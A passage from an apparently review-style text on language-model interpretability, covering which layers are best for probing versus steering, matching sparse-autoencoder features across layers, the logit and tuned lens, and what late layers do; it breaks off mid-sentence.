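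Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared the best layers for reading and steering emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe did best at layer 27, the last of 28 layers numbered from 0, and steering worked best at layer 20. They steered the model towards joy and had a separate classifier rate its text. An edit at layer 27 raised the rating by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. An edit at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and edits at four layers together raised it by 0.55.

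Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap between editing four layers and editing one. Between single layers the gap is about sevenfold, and with 30 prompts the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero. Layer 27 is also the last layer, where almost any edit to a feature that needs further processing should fail. Their comparison across models is more informative. Steering worked best between 48 and 74% of the way up the network in all three models, while the best probing depth ranged from 29 to 100%. In MiniCPM-o the order was reversed, and probing peaked at an earlier layer than steering.

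Edits for truth and honesty also lose effect near the top. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) deleted truth directions and counted how often a model that had answered truthfully stopped doing so. The effect was greatest at 60 to 75% of the depth and fell sharply in the very last layers. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) tested edits for the correctness of answers in DeepSeek-7B-Chat. The largest gains came from edits at layers 17 to 21 (on a scale from 0 to 30), while edits at layers 0 to 6 made the model less accurate than no edit.

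Other studies found that edits work best at earlier layers. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), honesty vectors worked best at layers 8 to 13, and after layer 17 they made the dishonest responses more likely again. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used layers 8 to 12 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen with the kind of patching that Marks and Tegmark used. The best layers come well before the end of the model in all these studies, but there is little reason to expect a single best layer, because the studies edit different things, from the truth of a statement to a disposition to answer honestly.

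A probe can still help choose which layer to edit. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) steered three models at the layer where the activations for the two sides of a behaviour were most clearly separated. This recovered a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer, and trying the three layers with the clearest separation recovered 97%. The shortfall was largest for hallucination in all three models, so the method may be less useful for steering towards truth.

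These findings are easier to reconcile if probe accuracy barely changes over many layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the layer chosen for Qwen had an average AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.960 for the best layer. When differences are that small, the exact layer where probe accuracy peaks means little. It can be far from the best layer to edit, even if editing would work well at many of the layers with near-peak accuracy.

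Later layers can undo edits in language models too. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering with a probe's direction at one layer disappeared within a few layers and didn't change the model's behaviour. Steering over a range of layers carried the effect through to the output, as repeated edits did in OthelloGPT. But later layers don't always undo an edit. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), edits at layers 10 to 14 moved the states towards those of truthful answers, and later layers often refined the states further.

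Researchers can also spread an edit unevenly over depth. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) gave layer $l$ a strength proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(l-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

so that the edit is strongest at layer $\mu$ and fades on both sides over a width set by $\sigma$. With the same total budget, this bell curve beat uniform, random and box-shaped allocations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Depth therefore matters even when the total strength of the edit is fixed.

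### Side effects and unnatural states

An edit aimed at one feature usually changes others. If $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 for two features, adding $\alpha u$ to the state shifts the reading along $v$ by

$$\alpha\,(u \cdot v)$$

If the directions for two features have a cosine of 0.1, an edit to the first feature that is ten times as large as its normal difference between "yes" and "no" would shift the second by a full normal difference, assuming both features vary over similar ranges. Li and colleagues tried to protect the other squares by adding a penalty for changing them. The average number of errors was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, so the penalty did not clearly help.

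Large edits can also push a state outside the range the later layers normally receive. Davis and colleagues used a vector half as long as the normalised state. Much smaller vectors had little or no effect, and vectors more than five times as long as the state made the model output nonsense. Even adding the model's own state from six tokens later impaired its predictions. The model then put only 62% of its probability on moves legal on the later board and 55% on moves legal on the current one. Editing many layers increases this risk, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their board edits, which covered all eight layers, may have been too strong.

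A successful edit shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that they rely on it in ordinary runs. Testing a random vector of the same length helps control for general damage, but it can't rule out that the edit triggers a response the model rarely uses. A failed edit is also ambiguous, because later layers can compensate for a change to a feature that the model does use. This self-repair can also hide the effect of removing whole layers.

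An edit that produces an unusual state can still be a valid test. Li and colleagues' edits worked slightly better on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors) than on ordinary boards (0.12 errors). OthelloGPT's later layers applied the rules correctly to these unreachable boards, even though the model had never received a game that led to one.

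## Following single features from layer to layer

Edits help show which layers respond to a feature, but not how the feature reaches those layers. It may stay in the residual stream after one layer writes it, or each layer may compute it again. To find out, researchers have to follow single features from layer to layer.

### How a feature persists, fades and disappears

The residual stream carries a feature forward without any layer recomputing it, but the feature can still shrink relative to the rest of the state. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 3 along a direction $v$ to a state of length 4 that is at right angles to $v$. The new state has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. If later layers add vectors of length 12 and 84, each at right angles to everything already in the state, its length grows to 13 and then 85, while its component along $v$ stays at 3.

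| Stage | Projection onto $v$ | Length of the state | Projection after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layer writes the feature | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Later layers add length 12 | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |
| Later layers add length 84 | 3 | 85 | 0.04 |
| A layer adds $-3v$ | 0 | 84.9 | 0 |

The projection stays at 3 in all three rows, but the feature's share of the total length falls from 0.60 to 0.04. Attention and the MLP read the rescaled state, so the signal they receive is 17 times weaker in the third row than in the first, although no layer has removed anything. A linear probe of the unscaled state can still find the full projection, so it could be equally accurate in every row. To keep the rescaled value at 0.60 after the vector of length 12 is added, a layer would have to add about 6.5 more along $v$.

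In the last row, a layer erases the feature by writing the opposite vector. This barely changes the length of the state, and the states before and after have a cosine similarity above 0.999, so two adjacent states can be almost identical even though the second has lost a feature. Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular next tokens, may do something similar to this erasure near the output.

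These lengths are invented, but real states do get longer with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this in several small models, and also found that states at adjacent layers are more alike in larger models. This similarity makes it plausible that many features persist, but we can't tell from it which ones do.

### Sparse autoencoders and why their features need matching

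Probes can follow only the features that a researcher has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate features without labels. It turns a state $h$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and then tries to rebuild the state from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list has many more entries than the state has coordinates. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ while the function $\sigma$, often with a penalty, keeps nearly all the entries at zero. Some SAEs keep only the $k$ largest entries, and others set every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which the SAE scales by the activation and adds to the rebuilt state. Researchers usually treat the decoder vector as the feature's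 direction. They then have a language model describe the feature from the texts that activate it most.

Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries of 16,384 features for every layer of the 2-billion-parameter model, whose states have 2,304 coordinates. Each SAE learns its own dictionary, with the features in arbitrary order, so feature 14,548 at layer 24 has no particular connection with feature 14,548 at layer 23. Anyone who wants to follow a feature from layer to layer has to match the dictionaries first.

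The simplest method compares decoder vectors. If $f$ is a feature's decoder vector at one layer and $d_1, d_2, \dots$ are the decoder vectors at another, all of length 1, the match is

$$j = \arg\max_k \; f \cdot d_k$$

Even an entirely new feature has a best match, so the size of the cosine matters. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.08. A cosine of 0.3 is well above that, but it still means that only 9% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

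Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, instead paired the features one to one. They searched for the permutation $P$ that minimises the total squared distance between partners,

$$\sum_i \lVert d_i^{A} - d_{P(i)}^{B} \rVert^2$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos$, so this method differs from the first mainly in that no two features can share a partner. Balagansky and colleagues also multiplied each feature's decoder vector by its activation threshold and divided its encoder vector by the same threshold, which improved the matches. This rescaling leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the lengths of the decoder vectors reflect how large states are at that layer.

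They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, by having a language model compare the descriptions of matched features. For features starting in layers 10, 12 and 20, the descriptions became less alike as the layers got further apart, but remained noticeably similar for about five layers. In the early layers, almost no matched pairs had the same meaning, and the share that did began to rise only after layer 10.

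Part of this early failure comes from the SAE dictionaries. The SAEs for layers 2, 3 and 4 had on average 141, 59 and 125 features active at a time, so they divided the states at very different levels of detail. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active features, matched features predicted the next layer's state considerably better. A feature that seems to disappear between two layers may therefore still be in the model but missing from the second layer's dictionary.

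### Where each feature comes from

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used cosine matching to trace features back to the part of the model that produced them. They too worked mainly on Gemma 2 2B, whose layers they number from 0 to 25. For a feature in the residual stream after a layer, they looked for the best match in the residual stream before that layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output.

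| Best match in the earlier residual stream | Best match in attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine | Low cosine | Carried over from the layer below |
| High cosine | High cosine | Carried over and processed by this layer |
| Low cosine | High cosine | New, written by this layer |
| Low cosine | Low cosine | Unexplained |

To check these interpretations on real text, they took 250 samples from each of four datasets (web pages, short stories, mathematics and Python code) and five random tokens from each sample. For every active feature, they recorded which of its three best matches were active at the same token. Features with different active matches tended to have different cosine similarities, so the decoder vectors alone contain useful information about where a feature comes from.

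The sources of features change with depth in three stages. Layers 0 to 5 show no clear pattern, and many features there have either no active match or one only in the earlier residual stream. The mix of sources is fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 onwards, the share of features from the residual stream alone rises, while the share from the MLP alone rises briefly at layer 18 and then declines. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the later layers create fewer new features and mostly pass on existing ones. SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, with the boundaries after layers 8 and 16 of 32.

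This is the most direct evidence so far that many features arise before the last third of a model and then persist. It also agrees with Poulis and colleagues' finding that truth directions are stable in late layers. But the largest group of features in Gemma had no active match, so the trend describes only the features whose origin the method can explain. Attention rarely appeared as a source in Gemma but often did in Llama, and Laptev and colleagues suspect that they had not trained their own SAEs for Gemma's attention well enough. The same feature can also have different sources at different tokens. A feature that came from attention alone had a 0.45 probability of also appearing in the group that came from both attention and the earlier residual stream.

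Matched features could be active together without one causing the other. Laptev and colleagues therefore deleted the earlier feature at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the later one switched off. Deleting the closest match worked much better than deleting one chosen at random from the five closest, so the ranking by cosine reflects cause and effect. When a feature had active matches in both the residual stream and the MLP, they usually had to delete both to switch it off. Often the later feature stayed active even after they deleted every match, so it also depended on something the method had missed.

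Laptev and colleagues chain the matches into what they call a flow graph. One example traces a particle physics feature backwards from layer 24, and most of its predecessors down to layer 8 also concern particle physics. At layer 7, the feature for particle physics measurements has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and classification, but only 0.30 with its best match at layer 6, which concerns the detection of dark matter. At layer 0, the chain ends in a feature described as neglect or care in families. Laptev and colleagues describe the layer 7 feature as processed, but it could equally be new, since 0.30 is a weak match. In some of their steering tests, they ended a chain wherever the cosine fell below 0.5. That rule would have cut this chain at layer 7 and also at layer 17, where the cosine was 0.48.

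### Steering with matched features

If a flow graph connects features that belong together, editing the whole chain should change the model's output more reliably than editing one feature. Laptev and colleagues first tried to suppress scientific concepts. They chose ten features, one at layer 3 and the rest at layers 18 to 24, and used flow graphs to find related features at other layers. The model then continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and GPT-4o-mini rated how coherent the text was and how much it discussed scientific concepts.

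Weakening the matched features at all layers up to a chosen depth suppressed the topic better than editing a single layer, and both did better than editing only the ten original features. The result also depended less on the exact strength of the edit. For four other themes, including weddings and religion, the matched features were strengthened instead. Editing several layers usually made the theme more prominent, but sometimes made the text less coherent.

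These results show that the matched features are useful for steering. They are weaker evidence that each chain follows one feature, because editing more layers also gives later layers less chance to undo the change, as in OthelloGPT. A control that edits the same number of unrelated features across the same layers would help separate the two explanations. A small test with research methods as the theme does favour the matches, because steering worked best at layer 5 although all the starting features were at layer 12 or later. Laptev and colleagues had not properly tuned the strength of these edits, so they treat the result as tentative.

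### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson and colleagues avoided having to match features between layers by training one SAE on the states from every layer, treating each state as a separate example. Each feature therefore has the same index and direction at every layer. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and allowed 32 active features per state. They expected that once a feature became active at a token, it would stay active at that token in all later layers.

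Most features were indeed active at several layers when Lawson and colleagues pooled 10 million tokens. On a single prompt, however, most were active at only one layer, and which layer it was could change from token to token. To measure this, they treated the layer $L$ at which a feature $J$ is active on a token $T$ as a random variable, weighted by the strength of the activation, and computed two ratios:

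$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\text{Var}(L)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

The first was between 54 and 88%, so the typical feature appears at a wide range of depths across tokens. The second was about 1 to 10%, so the feature's depth varies little for any given token.

Both figures are shares of variance, not counts of features that stay at one layer, but they can be roughly converted into a number of layers. A feature that is equally active at $n$ adjacent layers has a variance of $(n^2 - 1)/12$. In a 12-layer model whose activations are spread evenly over depth, the two ratios correspond to a feature that stays active for between 1.3 and 3.7 layers at a given token. That is shorter than the span of about five layers over which Balagansky and colleagues found similar meanings.

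The short lifetimes could partly come from how the SAE selects its active features. Lawson and colleagues standardised each state before passing it to the SAE, which then kept only the 32 strongest features. In the worked example, the feature's constant projection of 3 would shrink after rescaling, so the feature could soon drop out of the top 32 even though it is still present in the model's state. One could test this by measuring the projection along the feature's direction at later layers, whether or not the SAE marks the feature as active.

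Lawson and colleagues examined two other explanations. One was that the dictionary held several near-copies of each feature for different layers, but few pairs of decoder vectors were similar enough for that. The other was that the model changes its coordinates from layer to layer. To test the second, they applied a linear map, trained separately for each layer, to bring the states closer to the last layer's coordinates. Features then stayed active across somewhat more layers at a given token, but the overall results changed little.

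### Methods that build in links between layers

A third approach gives one feature a separate direction at each of several layers. In a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, a single list of features reads from and reconstructs several layers at once. A cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues described in 2025, predicts what the MLPs write. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer $s$ and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

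$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{s \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s \to \ell}\, a^{(s)}$$

where $a^{(s)}$ holds the activations of the features that read layer $s$. If several MLPs write versions of the same feature, the transcoder can represent all of them with one feature instead of a chain of matches.

But a method that assumes features span several layers is poorly suited to testing whether they do. Lawson and colleagues tried joining the states from all layers into one long vector, but abandoned the idea because it gives each feature a single activation across all layers, so its activity can't be plotted by layer. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which uses crosscoders to follow features through the training of an image model, also warns against treating crosscoder features as the network's true features.

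Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, keep a separate dictionary for each layer but train each one to predict which features will be active at the next. Training has two phases. First, the features at every layer learn to predict the next layer's full state, or the model's output in the case of the last layer, with 64 features active. The second phase allows only 32 and works backwards from the output. The last layer again learns to reproduce the model's predictions. The layer below then learns features from which it can predict the last layer's feature activations, and so on down to the first layer, minimising

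$$\lVert \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \rVert^2$$

where $z^{(t+1)}$ holds the next layer's actual feature activations and $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$ the predicted ones. The features at layer $t+1$ stay fixed while those at layer $t$ change.

To measure how clearly features lead to one another, Kaneko and colleagues multiplied each decoder vector by all the encoder vectors at the next layer and computed the share of total connection strength in the five strongest connections. In GPT-2 Large, this share was 0.231 for ordinary SAEs, 0.344 for cross-layer transcoders, 0.374 for crosscoders and 0.545 for their own method. It was lowest, at 0.207, when all layers shared one encoder, which suggests that forcing features to keep the same index number at every layer does little to reveal how they are related.

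Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the score is high partly because the method trains features to predict their successors. Tests on the model's output provide better evidence. Deleting the method's strongest features changed the output more than deleting those of the best comparable method, with an average effect of 0.216 against 0.185 over eight models. Steering with the method's features towards a given sentiment or truthful answers worked best in 15 of 16 comparisons when the size of the change in output was held equal. The method can therefore find features that both affect the output and have clear successors. These results don't show that most of what a model represents at a middle layer takes this form, because training may drop features that do little to predict the next layer's features.

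In their chains for GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations keeps a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, but some other features change. A feature for speech splits into one for what someone said and one for who said it, and a feature for local syntax gradually loses its successor.

### When matched features are not the same feature

The share of features with a match depends on what counts as a match. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.3. In Gemma-2-2B, 82.8% of the features at layer 0 had no match at layer 1, and 51.9% of those at layer 1 had none at layer 2. In later layers, fewer than 5% had no match. Yet Balagansky and colleagues, who also used Gemma Scope dictionaries, found almost no pairs with the same meaning in the first ten layers of this model. Poor feature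 descriptions may explain part of the gap, but a cosine similarity of 0.3 doesn't guarantee that two features share a meaning.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that only 2 to 3% of features matched a feature in the adjacent layer of a transformer trained on single-cell gene data. This transformer's residual stream also carries information forward by default, so either later layers change most features or the dictionaries represent similar states with different features.

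Two features with similar directions can also play different roles, one serving mainly as input to further computation in an early layer and the other mainly as a prediction in a late layer. Cho and colleagues selected features whose decoder vectors resembled the embedding of a single word, deleted each feature, and measured the drop in the model's score for that word. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope dictionaries, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. Deletions in the early layers disturbed the layers above them about seven times as much as deletions in the late layers did.

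Matching by decoder vector alone can hide such a change. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats each feature as a pair of vectors, one for what activates it and one for what it writes. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many features respond to a coherent group of input words, but almost none promote a coherent group of output words. By the last layer, more than half promote such a group, and hardly any respond to particular input words. In Gemma 2, each feature's two vectors are closely aligned, so decoder matching probably loses less information than in Llama.

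The choice of SAE also affects a feature's apparent role. Cho and colleagues compared two families of SAE on the same model, Gemma-3-1B. After they deleted a word's feature, the word kept roughly the same rank among the predictions read from that layer in 90.8% of cases with one family and 68.4% with the other. This difference comes from how the SAEs divided the model's states into features. Even two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights may give different results. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether matched features have the same effect on the output, and reporting the result alongside their cosine similarity.

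Dictionaries can also split a feature even when the model itself has changed nothing. Suppose the SAE at one layer has a single feature for countries, and the SAE at the next has two, for European and Asian countries, whose directions are at right angles. If the first direction lies halfway between the other two, its cosine with each is 0.71. Cosine matching from the later layer back to the earlier one traces both new features to the old one. One-to-one matching pairs the old feature with one of the new features and pairs the other with an unrelated feature.

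Finally, an SAE can miss a feature. The shared dictionaries of Lawson and colleagues left about 10% of the variance of the states unexplained in the Pythia models, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. The unexplained part can include features the model uses. The SAEs that Davis and colleagues trained on their chess model recovered less of the board than linear probes did, so following those SAE features from layer to layer would miss part of the board state.

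## What the last layers do

Several of the features in the earlier sections become harder to read near the last layer. Probes that have to work across different types of truth do best at intermediate layers, and the boards in the chess and checkers models are easiest to read some layers before the last. The last layer has to produce a state from which the unembedding can score every possible next token, so late layers may discard features to make room for the prediction. To test this, researchers need to know how far the prediction has developed at each layer.

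### Decoding a prediction early

The usual tool is the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding to an unfinished state. Write $F_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream at one position. The model's final scores are then

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(x^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

where $x^l$ is the state after layer $l$ of $L$, $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling before it. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

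$$\text{LogitLens}_l = W_U\,\text{norm}(x^{l})$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that its predictions for GPT-2 approach the model's final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer.

But training doesn't force a middle layer to use the coordinates that the unembedding reads. Suppose the unembedding scores the word "Paris" by the first coordinate of the state, and a middle layer writes its evidence for "Paris" into the second, giving $(0, 4)$. A later layer copies the second coordinate into the first, giving $(4, 4)$. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens scores "Paris" at 0 before the copy and 4 after it, even though the evidence was already in the second coordinate.

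*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that this weakness matters in practice. In the models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favours some tokens over others. Its average prediction differs from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average final predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

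Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l x^{l} + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the last layer. In the example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates would recover the score of 4 at the middle layer. Belrose and colleagues trained both to match the model's own final predictions rather than the correct next tokens, so that training would not reward the lens for learning information the model lacks. In the Pythia models, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth. A correction trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, so the coordinates seem to change gradually.

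The tuned lens can wrongly present a feature as a prediction. If the second coordinate in the example meant "this text is about the capital of France", and the model usually went on to output "Paris" in such texts, training would produce the same matrix. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to skip to the output on prompts that require intermediate steps the model doesn't write out. In terms of usable information, the logit lens measures how much of the final prediction one fixed map can extract at each layer, and the tuned lens measures how much the best linear correction can.

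### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how much a model depends on each layer. Without retraining, they either deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed it unchanged, or swapped it with its neighbour. They ran both tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, and also deleted layers in Microsoft's Phi models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the top token. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

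That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over a very large number of tokens. Lad and colleagues think the first layer extends the embedding by putting the token's vector into the form that all later layers need. Swapping the last two layers did about as much damage in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

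A middle layer may matter even if deleting it has little effect, because later layers can compensate for a missing layer, as they did for single edits in OthelloGPT, and many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its score on a broad multiple-choice exam but hurt its performance in mathematics.

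### Four proposed stages

Because the damage depended so much on depth, Lad and colleagues proposed that models process text in four stages. Their 2025 revision adds evidence from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models.

| Stage | Depth | Proposed function | Measurements behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deletion does severe damage, and attention favours nearby tokens |
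| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features from context | Probe accuracy rises, while the logit lens remains uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear, and the logit lens becomes steadily more certain |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features that are no longer needed and sharpen the prediction | Suppression neurons become common, and MLP outputs grow |

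For the first stage, they also found attention heads that assemble words. In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 of layer 2 copies information from the earlier pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece. The head doesn't show this pattern on random tokens that don't form a word.

The second stage matters most for features such as truth. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The logit lens spread its probability over many tokens until around the middle layers, where the probability began to concentrate on a few. The models therefore seem to build features for a while without making much progress towards the prediction.

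This evidence is only suggestive. The probes scored between about 50 and 65%, where guessing gives 50%, so the rise and fall amount to a few percentage points. The logit lens's predictions may also be uncertain only because the middle layers use different coordinates from the output. Belrose and colleagues found that tuned-lens predictions tend to improve with every layer, as even the logit lens's predictions did in OthelloGPT. A safer conclusion is that features become readable faster than the prediction forms. Lad and colleagues themselves call the boundaries between stages approximate and say that several stages can overlap within one layer.

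### Prediction neurons and suppression neurons

When a neuron in an MLP has activation $a$, it adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its vector of output weights. Leaving the rescaling aside, its direct effect on the scores of all tokens is

$$a\,W_U w$$

Most neurons have no strong direct effect on particular tokens. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a few tokens far more than it changes the rest, and a suppression neuron lowers a few scores in the same way. Lad and colleagues identified both kinds from the weights alone, using the kurtosis and skew of the entries of $W_U w$. High kurtosis means that a few entries are extreme, and the sign of the skew shows whether these are mostly increases or decreases.

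Across 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and become more common in later layers, until suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. Even where they are most common, these neurons make up no more than about 3% of a layer's neurons in GPT-2, 10% in Pythia and 25% in Phi. The method depends on the unembedding, so like the logit lens, it can miss middle-layer neurons that promote a token in other coordinates.

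Lad and colleagues tested whether late layers sharpen the prediction by running five consecutive layers twice each, in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on. Repeating layers in the second half made the final prediction more confident, and repeating layers at 80 to 90% of the depth also improved scores on standard benchmarks. These results support the idea that late layers sharpen the prediction, but they don't show that sharpening removes features.

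Suppression neurons could lower a probe's accuracy by partly cancelling the feature it reads. Suppose a middle layer writes a feature for "bank" in the sense of a riverside, which also raises the scores of "river", "water" and "fishing". If the sentence now needs a verb, suppression neurons can lower those scores by writing a vector that partly cancels the feature, which makes the meaning of "bank" harder for a probe to detect. One could test this by switching off the suppression neurons and checking whether probe accuracy still falls. The mechanism is less plausible for the feature that represents who owns a square in Othello, since that feature isn't tied to the score of any one move.

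### Three causes of a late decline

A feature can also weaken without any neuron cancelling it. Later layers may add so much to the state that the feature makes up only a small share of it, as in the earlier dilution example, or they may re-encode the feature along another direction. These causes affect probes differently. To see the difference, researchers need to distinguish probes trained separately at each layer from a probe trained at a middle layer and reused at later layers.

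| Cause | New probe at each layer | Probe reused from a middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Dilution | Accuracy can stay the same, unless the additions vary along the feature's direction | The signal stays the same in the raw state but shrinks after rescaling |
| Linear change of coordinates | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |

Most of the probe curves in this literature come from training a new probe at each layer. A linear change of coordinates therefore can't explain why the curves fall, because each new probe would learn the new direction. Such a change can explain why the logit lens fails in the middle layers, and why an edit direction from one layer may not work at another.

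Csordás and colleagues measured conditions for both dilution and erasure in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They expected the residual stream to grow from layer to layer. At the start of training, each attention or MLP step works on a rescaled state, so it adds a vector of about the same length to the running sum. Training could compensate by making the later layers' weights larger, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages this. In the trained model, each layer's contribution relative to the state was fairly constant in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle (most of all for attention), and rose again in the last few layers.

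They then computed the cosine between what each layer adds and the state it adds to. A negative cosine suggests that the layer is erasing existing content, while a positive cosine suggests that the layer is strengthening it. The cosine was mostly positive in the first few layers, negative through much of the rest of the first half, and turned positive again around the middle.

If the late layers mainly erased features, we would expect the opposite. But a layer can erase a feature even when the cosine is positive. Take a state $(3, 4)$ whose first coordinate is the feature, and a layer that adds $(-3, 4)$. The cosine between the two is $7/25 = 0.28$, but the new state is $(0, 8)$, and the feature is gone. Csordás and colleagues also caution that the measure can miss changes when a layer does several things at once. Their result is evidence against wholesale erasure near the end, but not against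 the removal of particular features.

### How much the second half contributes

If later layers no longer build on a feature, a decline in its readability costs the model little. To find out which layers build on which, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer $s$ at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed:

$$\frac{\lVert F_l - \bar{F}_l \rVert}{\lVert F_l \rVert}, \qquad l > s$$

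Here $F_l$ is what layer $l$ adds in a normal run and $\bar{F}_l$ is what it adds when the model skips layer $s$. The experiment used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the outputs of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later outputs much less but affected the final prediction about as much. The late layers therefore contribute to the prediction mostly without using one another's results.

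The contrast was sharper for effects on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at the tokens before a chosen point and measured the effect only after that point. Skipping most layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The experiment used few problems, but the team recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems, so the small values are more convincing than small averages would be.

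The logit lens's output also began to approach the final prediction at about the depth where this influence disappeared. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the prediction for the current token. If so, a feature used at later tokens must form by about the middle of this model, not just before the last layer.

Csordás and colleagues also expected the model to use more layers for harder problems, but the average depth of the layers that influence later tokens stayed about the same as questions required more reasoning steps or mathematics problems got harder. They tested 20 examples at each level. The truth probes of Poulis and colleagues did succeed at later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, but those probes read the state at the last token of a statement, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured influence on later tokens. The two results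 could both hold if the model finishes checking a sum in late layers and little of that work influences later tokens.

A comparison of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B helps explain why the 16-layer chess model formed its representation of the board so late. Researchers trained linear maps to predict the larger model's states from the smaller model's, for every pair of layers. The best matches were between layers at about the same fraction of the depth in each model, so the larger model seems to spread similar computation over more layers. Likewise, the board became most readable at about the same fraction of the depth in both chess models.

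What a model has to predict may also affect how it uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues trained some small models to predict both the text of mathematics questions and the answers, and others to predict only the answers. The answer-only models used more of their layers when processing the answer, possibly because they didn't have to model the unpredictable wording of the questions. This finding is based on four examples.

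### When predictions settle

Not every token needs the whole stack. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured how early each prediction comes close to its final form in models trained to reason at length. At each layer $l$ they decoded a distribution $p_l$ with the unembedding and compared it with the final distribution $p_L$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A token settles at layer

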